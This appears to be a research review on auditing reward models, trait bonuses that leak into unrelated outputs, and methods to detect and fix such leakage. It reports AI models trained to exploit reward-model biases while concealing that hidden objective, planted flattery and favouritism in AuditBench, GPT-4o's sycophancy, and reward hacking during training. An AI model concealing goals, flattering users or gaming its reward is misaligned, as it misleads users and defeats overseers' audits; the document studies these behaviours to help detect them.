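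In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, "LOVE" scored highest, at 4.56. The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violent crime, but "blacks" and "pathologist" were also near the bottom, both at −9.25. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to references to certain groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. They suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible. This would be a stand-in error, since hateful answers often mention these groups and a reward model could learn to penalise the mention instead of the hatred.

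The rankings also differed a lot between reward models, even those from the same developer, so an audit of one is a poor guide to another's preferences. Common words tended to score too high.

This method needs only scores and a list of tokens, and it can find any single word that stands out, even one nobody suspected. But one-word answers are very unlike normal ones. "Pathologist" is a strange answer to that question, so its low score doesn't show that the model would penalise medical advice to see one. Similarly, the method could show that "goblin" scores higher than "troll", but not that a reward favours goblin metaphors in a paragraph about ovens. Christian and colleagues extended the search to sequences of several tokens, using an optimisation method that also needs the reward model's weights.

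### What current reward models still get wrong

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models for known problems. Four were recent, including the leader on RewardBench 2, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

One test for length bias used school maths problems, where an answer can be longer without being more correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a correct answer of about 480 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at either length. The older model showed the familiar bias towards length, doing much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones did worse when it was long, so a shorter wrong answer sometimes beat a longer correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long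 answers and seem to have overcorrected. An audit that checked only for a preference for long answers would have missed this opposite bias.

All five reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every model scored the confident one higher, although the hedged answer is less misleading. If developers add a bonus for candour about uncertainty, it therefore has to outweigh a penalty for the same behaviour in the ordinary reward.

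Fein and colleagues also found that sycophancy remained a problem. They found two problems that earlier work had not described: scores were affected by the order in which answers appeared and by their resemblance to the writing style of particular language models. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that their four reward models favoured sycophantic answers no more than people did. Whether sycophancy counts as a reward model's mistake therefore depends partly on whether the model is judged by what people prefer or by what is good for them.

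All these tests require a person to decide in advance what to look for. Otherwise, they need little more than the reward model's ordinary scores and a set of questions with known answers.

### Does a better benchmark score mean less bias?

Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on a benchmark. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 24 models' scores on the original RewardBench with their social biases. Thirteen were dedicated reward models, and the other 11 were language models that can also act as reward models.

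Benchmark scores correlated strongly with accuracy on questions about safety, morality and ethics (rank correlation 0.80). They correlated less strongly with avoidance of stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance, and in a separate test of gender bias it was close to zero.

Even the correlations for race and religion may not help anyone choose between two similar reward models, because they disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared each model only with others built on the same base model. Higher-ranked reward models tend to come from certain families, such as Llama 3, and those families avoid these stereotypes more. The base model predicted stereotype avoidance better than rank did.

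An overall bias score can also be misleading. For an earlier Skywork reward model, Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured how often a sentence that went against a stereotype scored higher than one that repeated it. Converted from log-odds to percentages, their results are:

| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs in which the sentence against it scored higher |
|---|---|
| Religion | 60% |
| Race | 57% |
| Profession | 42% |
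| Gender | 36% |
| All pairs | 49% |

The overall figure looks almost perfectly neutral because opposite biases cancel.

Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. The reward model ArmoRM-8B showed essentially no preference between "he" and "she" in one test, but in another it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. Small changes to the prompt also changed the results. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, but in only about 13% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text. A finding that depends on one wording could be a false alarm, so an audit should try several.

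### Auditing a trait bonus

None of these studies tested a bonus that applies only under a stated condition. Their methods can be adapted to such a bonus, but the audit has to cover prompts both inside and outside the intended condition.

Where the bonus is meant to apply, the main thing to test is whether it rewards the trait or a stand-in. For the Nerdy reward, one could compare the scores of two equally playful answers, one calling an oven a "filthy little goblin" and the other a "filthy little furnace". Swapping the image keeps the length and tone nearly the same, whereas adding a goblin to one answer would change them. If the goblin version reliably scores higher, the reward favours something besides playfulness.

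Outside the condition, the bonus should be exactly zero, and developers can check that first. They also need to know how the ordinary reward scores the trait there. As the experiments by Li and colleagues suggest, the ordinary reward can push a leaking behaviour back down only if it gives that behaviour a lower score. An audit might produce uplifts like these invented ones:

| Change to the answer | Bonus, with the Nerdy prompt | Ordinary reward, with the Nerdy prompt | Ordinary reward, without it |
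|---|---|---|---|
| A plain remark becomes a joke | +0.50 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| The joke's image becomes a goblin | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Outside the setting, the ordinary reward discourages jokes, but only the KL penalty discourages changing an image to a goblin. Goblins could therefore have a higher leakage ratio than jokes, even though their bonus is less than half as large. This prediction comes from the first-order account of training and would need testing in an actual model.

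The prompts outside the condition should include ordinary requests, near misses such as a request for "a bit of humour", and cases where the trait would be unwelcome, such as a message about a death. If developers plan to reuse high-scoring answers as training examples, they should also run the audit on Nerdy answers with the Nerdy prompt removed, because a later model might be trained on them in that form.

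Each group of prompts has to be fairly large. If score differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 1, it takes 400 pairs to detect an uplift of 0.1 at about two standard errors. An audit with 50 pairs per group could easily miss an effect that training would amplify over thousands of updates.

A reward model audit depends on which answers it tests as well as how many. It uses a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the *audit distribution*. As training changes the policy, it produces different answers, called the *policy-induced distribution*, and the reward model may score these in ways the audit did not reveal. Developers can reduce this mismatch by saving copies of the policy during a short trial run, sampling answers from them and making new counterfactual pairs from those answers.

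## How can leakage be detected in the trained model?

Because leakage happens in the policy, finding it means comparing trained models.

### Two runs that differ only in the bonus

The cleanest comparison is between two training runs that start from the same model, with the trait bonus included in only one. Both runs use the same ordinary reward, number of steps and prompts, including the prompts on which the bonus applies. If OpenAI had compared its Nerdy training with a run that never used the Nerdy prompt, it could not have separated the effect of the reward from the effect of training on that prompt.

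Developers then sample answers from both models, inside and outside the intended condition, and calculate the leakage ratio. They should do this at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, because leakage can grow or fade. These invented goblin rates show one way it could go:

| Training step | Inside, without bonus | Inside, with bonus | Outside, without bonus | Outside, with bonus | Leakage ratio |
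|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.76 |
| 400 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.42 |
| 800 | 1.0% | 7.0% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.09 |

A KL penalty on ordinary prompts could cause a decline like this. Someone who tested only at step 800 would conclude that little had leaked. But if training had stopped at step 400, the released model would mention goblins twice as often in ordinary answers.

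*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends a check that takes less compute, which is to measure the KL divergence from the base model on neutral prompts every 25 to 50 steps. This can catch a general change in behaviour but is nearly useless for a rare habit, because doubling the share of answers that mention goblins from 0.1% to 0.2% requires a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats.

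### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose goblins appear in 0.1% of ordinary answers without the bonus, and developers want to notice if the bonus doubles that rate. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The usual approximation for the number of answers needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \left[ p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) \right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

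where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_2 = 0.002$, $n$ is about 23,500. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 answers per model. These numbers apply to each group of prompts that developers want to check separately, so an audit that looks at ordinary requests, requests for humour and messages about a death needs three such samples.

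Detecting a change also takes fewer answers than measuring its size. With 23,500 answers each, one model would mention goblins about 24 times and the other about 47 times. The 95% confidence interval for the change in log-odds would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.2. If the log-odds changed by exactly 2 inside the condition, the leakage ratio could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Narrowing the log-odds interval to ±0.2 would take about 150,000 answers from each model.

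The formula also assumes that answers are independent, but ten answers to the same prompt are not. If the prompt is about fantasy games, for example, all ten are more likely to mention goblins. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) handles a similar problem by treating each question and all its paraphrases as a single unit in the statistics. It is usually better to sample one answer to each of many prompts than many answers to a few.

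Kaplan also recommends a *null test*, in which the auditor draws two samples from one unchanged model and compares them as if they came from different models. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much of any later difference could be noise. *Objective Matters* (2026) shows why this test is needed. After researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on small and medium amounts of maths problems, most of the shifts they measured in traits such as narcissism were too small to distinguish from no change.

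A null test on one model doesn't account for the randomness of training, because two runs with identical settings sample different answers and produce models with somewhat different habits. Suppose the log-odds of a goblin vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.42, so developers couldn't clearly distinguish a doubling of the odds (a change of 0.69) from random variation between runs, however many answers they sampled. Averaging over five pairs of runs would cut the 0.42 to 0.19. Kim and Choi trained 40 pairs per cell to detect their small effects, but their models were tiny. For a large model, developers may have to run the repeats on a smaller version or over a short stretch of training, and hope that the result carries over.

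Detecting many traits requires a judge instead of a word search, and the judge's mistakes increase the number of answers needed. Suppose a judge catches every real case but also wrongly reports the trait in 1% of answers. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% then looks like a rise from about 1.1% to 1.2%, which takes around 180,000 answers per model to detect. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change. This is true of the average if the judge can detect the change, but the extra noise remains. For the more common behaviours that Kaplan tested, most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so asking more questions helped more than finding a better judge.

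### Looking for changes that nobody named

Instead of waiting for someone to notice a word such as "goblin", developers can count every word. For each word, they compare the share of answers that contain it in the two runs. (Counting answers is safer than counting uses, because one long story about goblins could contain the word fifty times.)

If 20,000 words are tested at the 5% level, about 1,000 will appear to change by chance. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each word's p-value must be below 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. Detecting the doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% then takes about 92,000 answers per model, nearly four times as many as before.

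The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the words by p-value, from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/20{,}000$, and keeps every word up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the words it keeps are false alarms. One can also use one sample to pick suspect words and a fresh sample to test them. With 40 suspect words, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/40, and the second sample needs about 50,000 answers per model.

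Word counts miss changes in tone, structure or willingness to help. Developers can look for these by having a language model describe the differences between pairs of answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A third model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". A judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

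Kempf and colleagues used the method to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found several undocumented changes. They confirmed one by counting the answers that contained a table, whose share had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method also worked on a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. It detected the harmful advice and, less expectedly, a drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

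It failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The 1,000 prompts rarely called for answers that would reveal this assumption, so the answers showed no sign of it. A rare word is also hard to detect this way, because a habit that appears in 0.2% of answers would turn up about twice in 1,000. Word counts over a large sample can catch such rare, specific changes, so they complement language models, which can describe common but diffuse ones.

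Developers who can see token probabilities can also compare them between models. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs two models over the same text, finds the tokens whose scores changed most at each position, and ranks them by how often they appear among the largest changes. If training tripled the probability of "goblin" from one in a million to three in a million, nobody would notice by sampling, but the change in score would be visible at every position where it occurred. *Diff Mining* found informative shifts even on text unrelated to the trained behaviour. A related comparison by Kempf and colleagues turned up mostly formatting, so this approach seems better suited to detecting verbal habits than changes of attitude.

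For systems that act as well as chat, *Hodoscope* (2026) summarises each action and looks for kinds of action that are more frequent in one group than another. A person then decides which are misbehaviour. All of these methods require that last step, since many differences between two models are harmless or intended.

### Reading a trait from the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, its *activations*. A *persona vector* is a direction in the space of these lists that tracks one trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) gives the standard recipe. Researchers instruct a model to show a trait, such as playfulness, and collect its answers. They then instruct it to avoid the trait and collect more. The vector for a layer is the difference between the average activations in the two sets:

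$$v = \text{mean activation with the trait} - \text{mean activation without it}$$

Developers could audit a bonus by running both trained models on the same ordinary prompts, subtracting one model's average activations from the other's, and measuring how much of the difference lies along $v$. This measurement could detect a shift towards playfulness before it changed many answers.

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality. Adding or subtracting a vector also changed a model's behaviour, much as raising or lowering the toxic-persona feature did in GPT-4o. The vectors seem stable enough to follow through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from early checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B, and these vectors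 still influenced the corresponding traits in the finished chatbot.

The strongest test of the idea as an alarm comes from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). Its monitor tracked seven trait directions and classified 468 checkpoints that were not used to build it. It missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones. Dangerous checkpoints are presumably rarer in ordinary use. If only 1% were dangerous, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false at the same error rates.

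#### Where the readings can mislead

A shift along a persona vector may have nothing to do with the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examined 24 versions of one model, each fine-tuned on a different trait, and found that about half the size of each shift lay along a direction common to all of them, which came from fine-tuning in general. Traits that looked like opposites in the models' behaviour did not produce opposite shifts in their activations. An audit that compares a trained model only with its starting point could therefore mistake the ordinary effects of training for leakage. Comparing the trained model with the paired run, which went through the same training without the bonus, should remove most of the common part.

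A trait direction can also be better at measuring a trait than at changing the model's behavior. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) derived directions for five human personality traits by having Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters. The directions separated words associated with high and low levels of each trait well. Steering the model along them changed its choices on a questionnaire but had little influence on its open-ended answers. A change measured along a trait direction is therefore a reason to examine the model's answers more closely, but it doesn't by itself show that users will notice a difference.

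A model can also shift internally while its answers look unchanged. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal readings and the answers moved together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, the internal readings moved steadily as the harmful share rose, but the answers didn't change noticeably until that share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily too. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide some of the change.

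The two models were small and their training data was deliberately bad, so the size of the effect may not hold in other settings. Still, many products let users or operators shorten the reasoning to save money, and testing only with full reasoning might miss leakage that appears when it is shortened. Sampling answers under both conditions takes little extra work.

### Comparing models feature by feature

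A persona vector requires someone to name the trait first. A sparse autoencoder can supply candidates instead. Wang and colleagues used one with 2.1 million features to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. They ranked the features by how much their average activity on a set of test prompts had increased after fine-tuning, and tested the top 1,000.

The toxic-persona feature gave warning before the model's answers became misaligned. When only 5% of the training examples contained bad code or bad health advice, the feature was already substantially more active, but the model still scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although the same test had not detected misalignment in that model.

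Increases in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the researchers had used nine misaligned models to choose the feature, so the result probably overstates how well it detects misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring*, which tested on new checkpoints, monitors based on sparse autoencoders missed 32% to 42% of the dangerous ones.

Wang and colleagues also knew what to look for, because they had already seen the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it. In one variation, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, not the misalignment test. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. A person could read through 100 features but might not be able to tell which ones mattered.

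Standard sparse autoencoders work best when the two models are similar, as they are after a short fine-tune. *Crosscoders* learn one set of features for both models and can compare models that differ more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used them on models with different designs and presents the method as a first step towards finding unknown differences, which researchers must then confirm by other means. For a single trait bonus, the paired runs should usually be similar enough for a standard sparse autoencoder.

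### Blind audits of models with known flaws

An audit method is hard to test on a model whose flaws nobody knows. Researchers therefore build *model organisms*, models with a known flaw, and give them to auditors who don't know what the flaw is.

The best-known case is a 2025 Anthropic experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models. The documents described 52 biases in these models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing.

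The model began to exploit the five biases it had never received a reward for, and it picked up new ones from news articles placed in its prompt. This happened much less when the researchers left out the invented documents. Gradient sharing between similar behaviours therefore cannot fully explain the spread, which depended on facts the model had learned earlier. The effect of a reward can apparently spread to any behaviour the model has learned to associate with reward.

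Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this:

| Team | Access | Route to the hidden objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse-autoencoder feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviours in conversation, then such a feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Hints in the model's answers, then keyword searches of the data | 10 |
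| 4 | The model's answers only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Team 3 got its hints from *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues. One opening had the model plan its reply in a "hidden scratchpad" and list what it should not mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models.

The table is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it first appears, because Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to Team 1's prompt would have worked as well. One of the invented documents came up 20th among millions. The three successful teams all had the training data, and the documents in it stated the secret outright. Team 4 had neither the data nor the weights, and its members came from outside Anthropic, so we can't tell from its failure which kind of access mattered most.

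When a reward for one trait affects a model's other outputs, usually no training document explains the effect. Searching the training data can still help if someone knows what to search for. For example, OpenAI found mentions of goblins in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5.

#### The replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built and publicly released a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Their model also exploited biases that they had held back.

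The replication was less successful at extracting the secret. In the original experiment, Marks and colleagues had the model complete ordinary text about "the assistant" outside any conversation, and 11.4% of the completions revealed something about the biases. In the replication, the rate fell to nearly zero after concealment training. Questioning a model is therefore unreliable if its training has discouraged the answer.

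In the replication, researchers found one sparse-autoencoder feature that became active exactly where the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding a pointless decimal place. Another group had built the autoencoder and had not trained it on the invented documents. However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers ran no blind game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have recognised it.

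#### AuditBench

Two models and four teams are too few to compare methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, one for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard.

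| Agent's tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

Without the second model's help, the first three techniques added nothing. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Sparse autoencoders also helped little on average, although on one group of models they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The pressure towards honesty did harm because models reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up those false reports.

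The success rate depended as much on how the researchers had trained a model as on the tools. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training in concealment. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A trait that leaks from a bonus resembles this harder case because it also comes from examples of behaviour instead of documents about it. But developers don't normally train a model to conceal a playful style, and ordinary chat reliably exposed the planted flattery.

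One planted behaviour was designed to depend on who the user was. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who made that claim. The agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. An outside auditor who doesn't know where a bonus applied could get a clue the same way.

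AuditBench's agent examined each model in isolation. Developers testing a trait bonus have an easier job because they know which reward they added and can compare the model with one trained without that reward.

### The warning OpenAI set aside

A developer can also receive a correct warning and release the model anyway. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released.

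The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The sycophancy looks like a stand-in error, with users' approval standing in for helpfulness. It was not leakage from an intended condition, because OpenAI didn't restrict the new reward to a particular setting.

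Before release, the standard tests of the model's behaviour mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model based on the positive results from users and later called that decision wrong.

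The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI says that such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward was also based on those ratings. A model trained to earn more approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better.

Testing the changes one at a time could also miss the problem. OpenAI says each had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose the feedback reward causes sycophancy only after another change has weakened the main reward. Adding the feedback reward to the old training recipe would then not increase sycophancy, but removing it from the new recipe would make the sycophancy disappear. Paired runs should therefore compare the complete new recipe with the same recipe without the reward being tested.

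After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised more ways for users to try a model and give feedback before release.

Developers can turn testers' unease into a measurement quite cheaply. They could show people 400 pairs of answers, each with one from the old model and one from the new, without saying which is which, and ask which answer is more flattering. If people pick the new model's answer 57% of the time on average, this test has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

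## What reduces the spread, and what do the fixes disturb?

Developers who find that a trait bonus has affected other outputs can change the reward, the training data, the training prompts, or the model's weights and activations. Like the bonus, any of these fixes can change an *off-target feature*, which is an attribute of the answers that developers did not intend to change. A fix therefore needs the same kind of test as a bonus, with paired runs and measurements of more than the behaviour it targets.

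### Changing the reward

The most direct fix is to remove the bonus, but this gives up the trait developers wanted and doesn't undo what the model has already learned. Making the bonus smaller may achieve little, because GRPO cancels out the bonus's size whenever the answers in a group differ only in the trait. Developers can instead keep the bonus and subtract a penalty for the unwanted feature.

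A penalty applies only to the feature it targets. If a Nerdy reward adds 0.2 for any creature metaphor, a penalty of 0.2 on the word "goblin" cancels the reward for goblin metaphors, but metaphors about trolls and pigeons still receive it.

GRPO can also magnify the preferences that remain after one is removed. Suppose a prompt yields four answers. Two are long and earn 0.5 each for their length, one is short and earns 0.05 for sounding confident, and the last is short and earns nothing. After standardisation, the confident answer has an advantage of −0.89, so training makes it less probable. If developers remove the reward for length, the confident answer's advantage becomes +1.73, because only confidence now affects the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a fix for one bias shifts the policy towards another.

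#### What a length penalty did to confidence

Lamparth and colleagues showed this with their three-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
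| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell them apart. The penalised model was more confident but less often right, and its confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

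The runs without a penalty show that the penalty caused the overconfidence. They used the same prompts, reward model and number of steps as the penalised runs, so the penalty was the only systematic difference. Without it, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original Llama's level. If Lamparth and colleagues had compared only the penalised model with the original, they could not have ruled out the reinforcement learning itself as the cause, since reward models tend to favour confident answers.

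It is less clear how the penalty had this effect. Lamparth and colleagues describe it as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that the penalty discourages hedging directly, because hedges make answers longer. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens, for which the strongest setting deducts about 0.7 points. This would discourage hedging even if the reward model scored hedged and unhedged answers equally. The explanation fits the unpenalised runs well, since the reward model alone did not raise confidence. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to recall a fact before committing to it, which could explain why free-form accuracy fell while multiple-choice accuracy didn't.

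Even when two features are linked, a fix for one may not disturb the other. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, they found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. They found no significant change in sycophancy in the GRPO runs, even though a length penalty might be expected to increase it by favoring shorter answers.

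#### A length correction that passed its own test

A correction can also remove a bias on average while leaving it in the comparisons that training uses. Huang and colleagues published a method that estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length across many answers, then subtracts that trend. Lamparth and colleagues retested it on five reward models. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

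That figure pools answers to different prompts, but GRPO and best-of-N selection (in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one) compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 2.0 and 1.0, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that score 2.5 and 1.5. The pooled correlation between length and score is zero, even though the shorter answer scores one point higher on both prompts.

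The re-test found this kind of problem. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers within individual AlpacaEval prompts, and for three of them the correlation between score and length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers, and the four strongest did so more than before. Best-of-N selection with the corrected scores chose better AlpacaEval answers for two reward models and worse ones for two others. Accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points for one model.

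Fein and colleagues use another method, which finds and removes a direction in the reward model's activations that tracks a bias. It did better in the same re-test, with better answers for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published fixes for biases in preference training. In five cases, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 studies measured an improvement in the model's actual outputs but did not track a stated set of other biases, and the remaining 13 did not measure the effect on output quality. None provided enough evidence to rule out substitution, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot rule it out.

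#### Penalties that change during training

If a policy keeps finding new ways to exploit a reward, developers can keep adding penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to reward, and can add one new penalty. A second model checks every new answer against the current list of penalties and subtracts 0.5 points for each pattern it finds. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

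Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying as a counsellor and writing short stories. They measured quality on outside benchmarks:

| Task and reward | Best score during training | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
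| Stories, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In story writing, the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

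The penalties reduced such habits without eliminating them. At the end of training, counselling replies contained on average fewer than two of the listed patterns, compared with more than four without penalties. The scores still fell slightly from their peak. Quality rose on all five aspects of counselling that the benchmark covers, but the experiments did not measure stated confidence or behaviour on unrelated tasks.

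This method can react only to patterns that are already fairly common, because the proposing model must find a pattern in answers to at least two different prompts. A word that appears in 0.1% of answers would show up in two of 32 answers in only about one check out of 2,000, so the method would almost certainly have missed the early goblins.

#### Several judges instead of one

Using more than one judge is another way to keep a single reward model's quirks out of training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using a language model as the judge to score each answer against written criteria. They tried five different judges with the same criteria, and the trained models scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training.

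Averaging two judges' scores gave 0.307 on HealthBench, compared with 0.338 for the better judge alone. Liu and colleagues raised the score to 0.347 by also excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. They replaced each such answer's reward with the group's mean, which made its advantage zero. Their best ensemble, which also gave more weight to judges that were more certain of their ratings, scored 0.364. GPT-4o-mini both graded the HealthBench answers and served as one of the training judges, so some of the gain in ensembles that included it may come from fitting the grader.

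Averaging judges' scores weakens a quirk that only one judge has, but it can't remove one that all of them share. If two judges each add 0.3 for a longer answer and one of them also adds 0.2 for a goblin, the average still adds 0.3 for length and adds 0.1 for the goblin. GRPO's standardisation can restore the goblin's full effect in groups where nothing else differs. Excluding answers the judges disagree on wouldn't help with a small quirk either, because the first ensemble dropped an answer only when its two ratings were at least three points apart on a ten-point scale.

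The judges in these experiments shared a bias toward long answers. Before training, 4% of answers reached a cut-off of 4,000 characters. After training with a single judge, between 16% and 97% did, depending on the judge. For the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty reduced the share to 0.2%, and the model's score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. This result looks cleaner than the Llama one, but the test cut off answers at about 1,024 tokens, so long answers lost points partly because their endings were missing. An overall medical score could also hide a change in how confident the model sounds.

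### Changing the data

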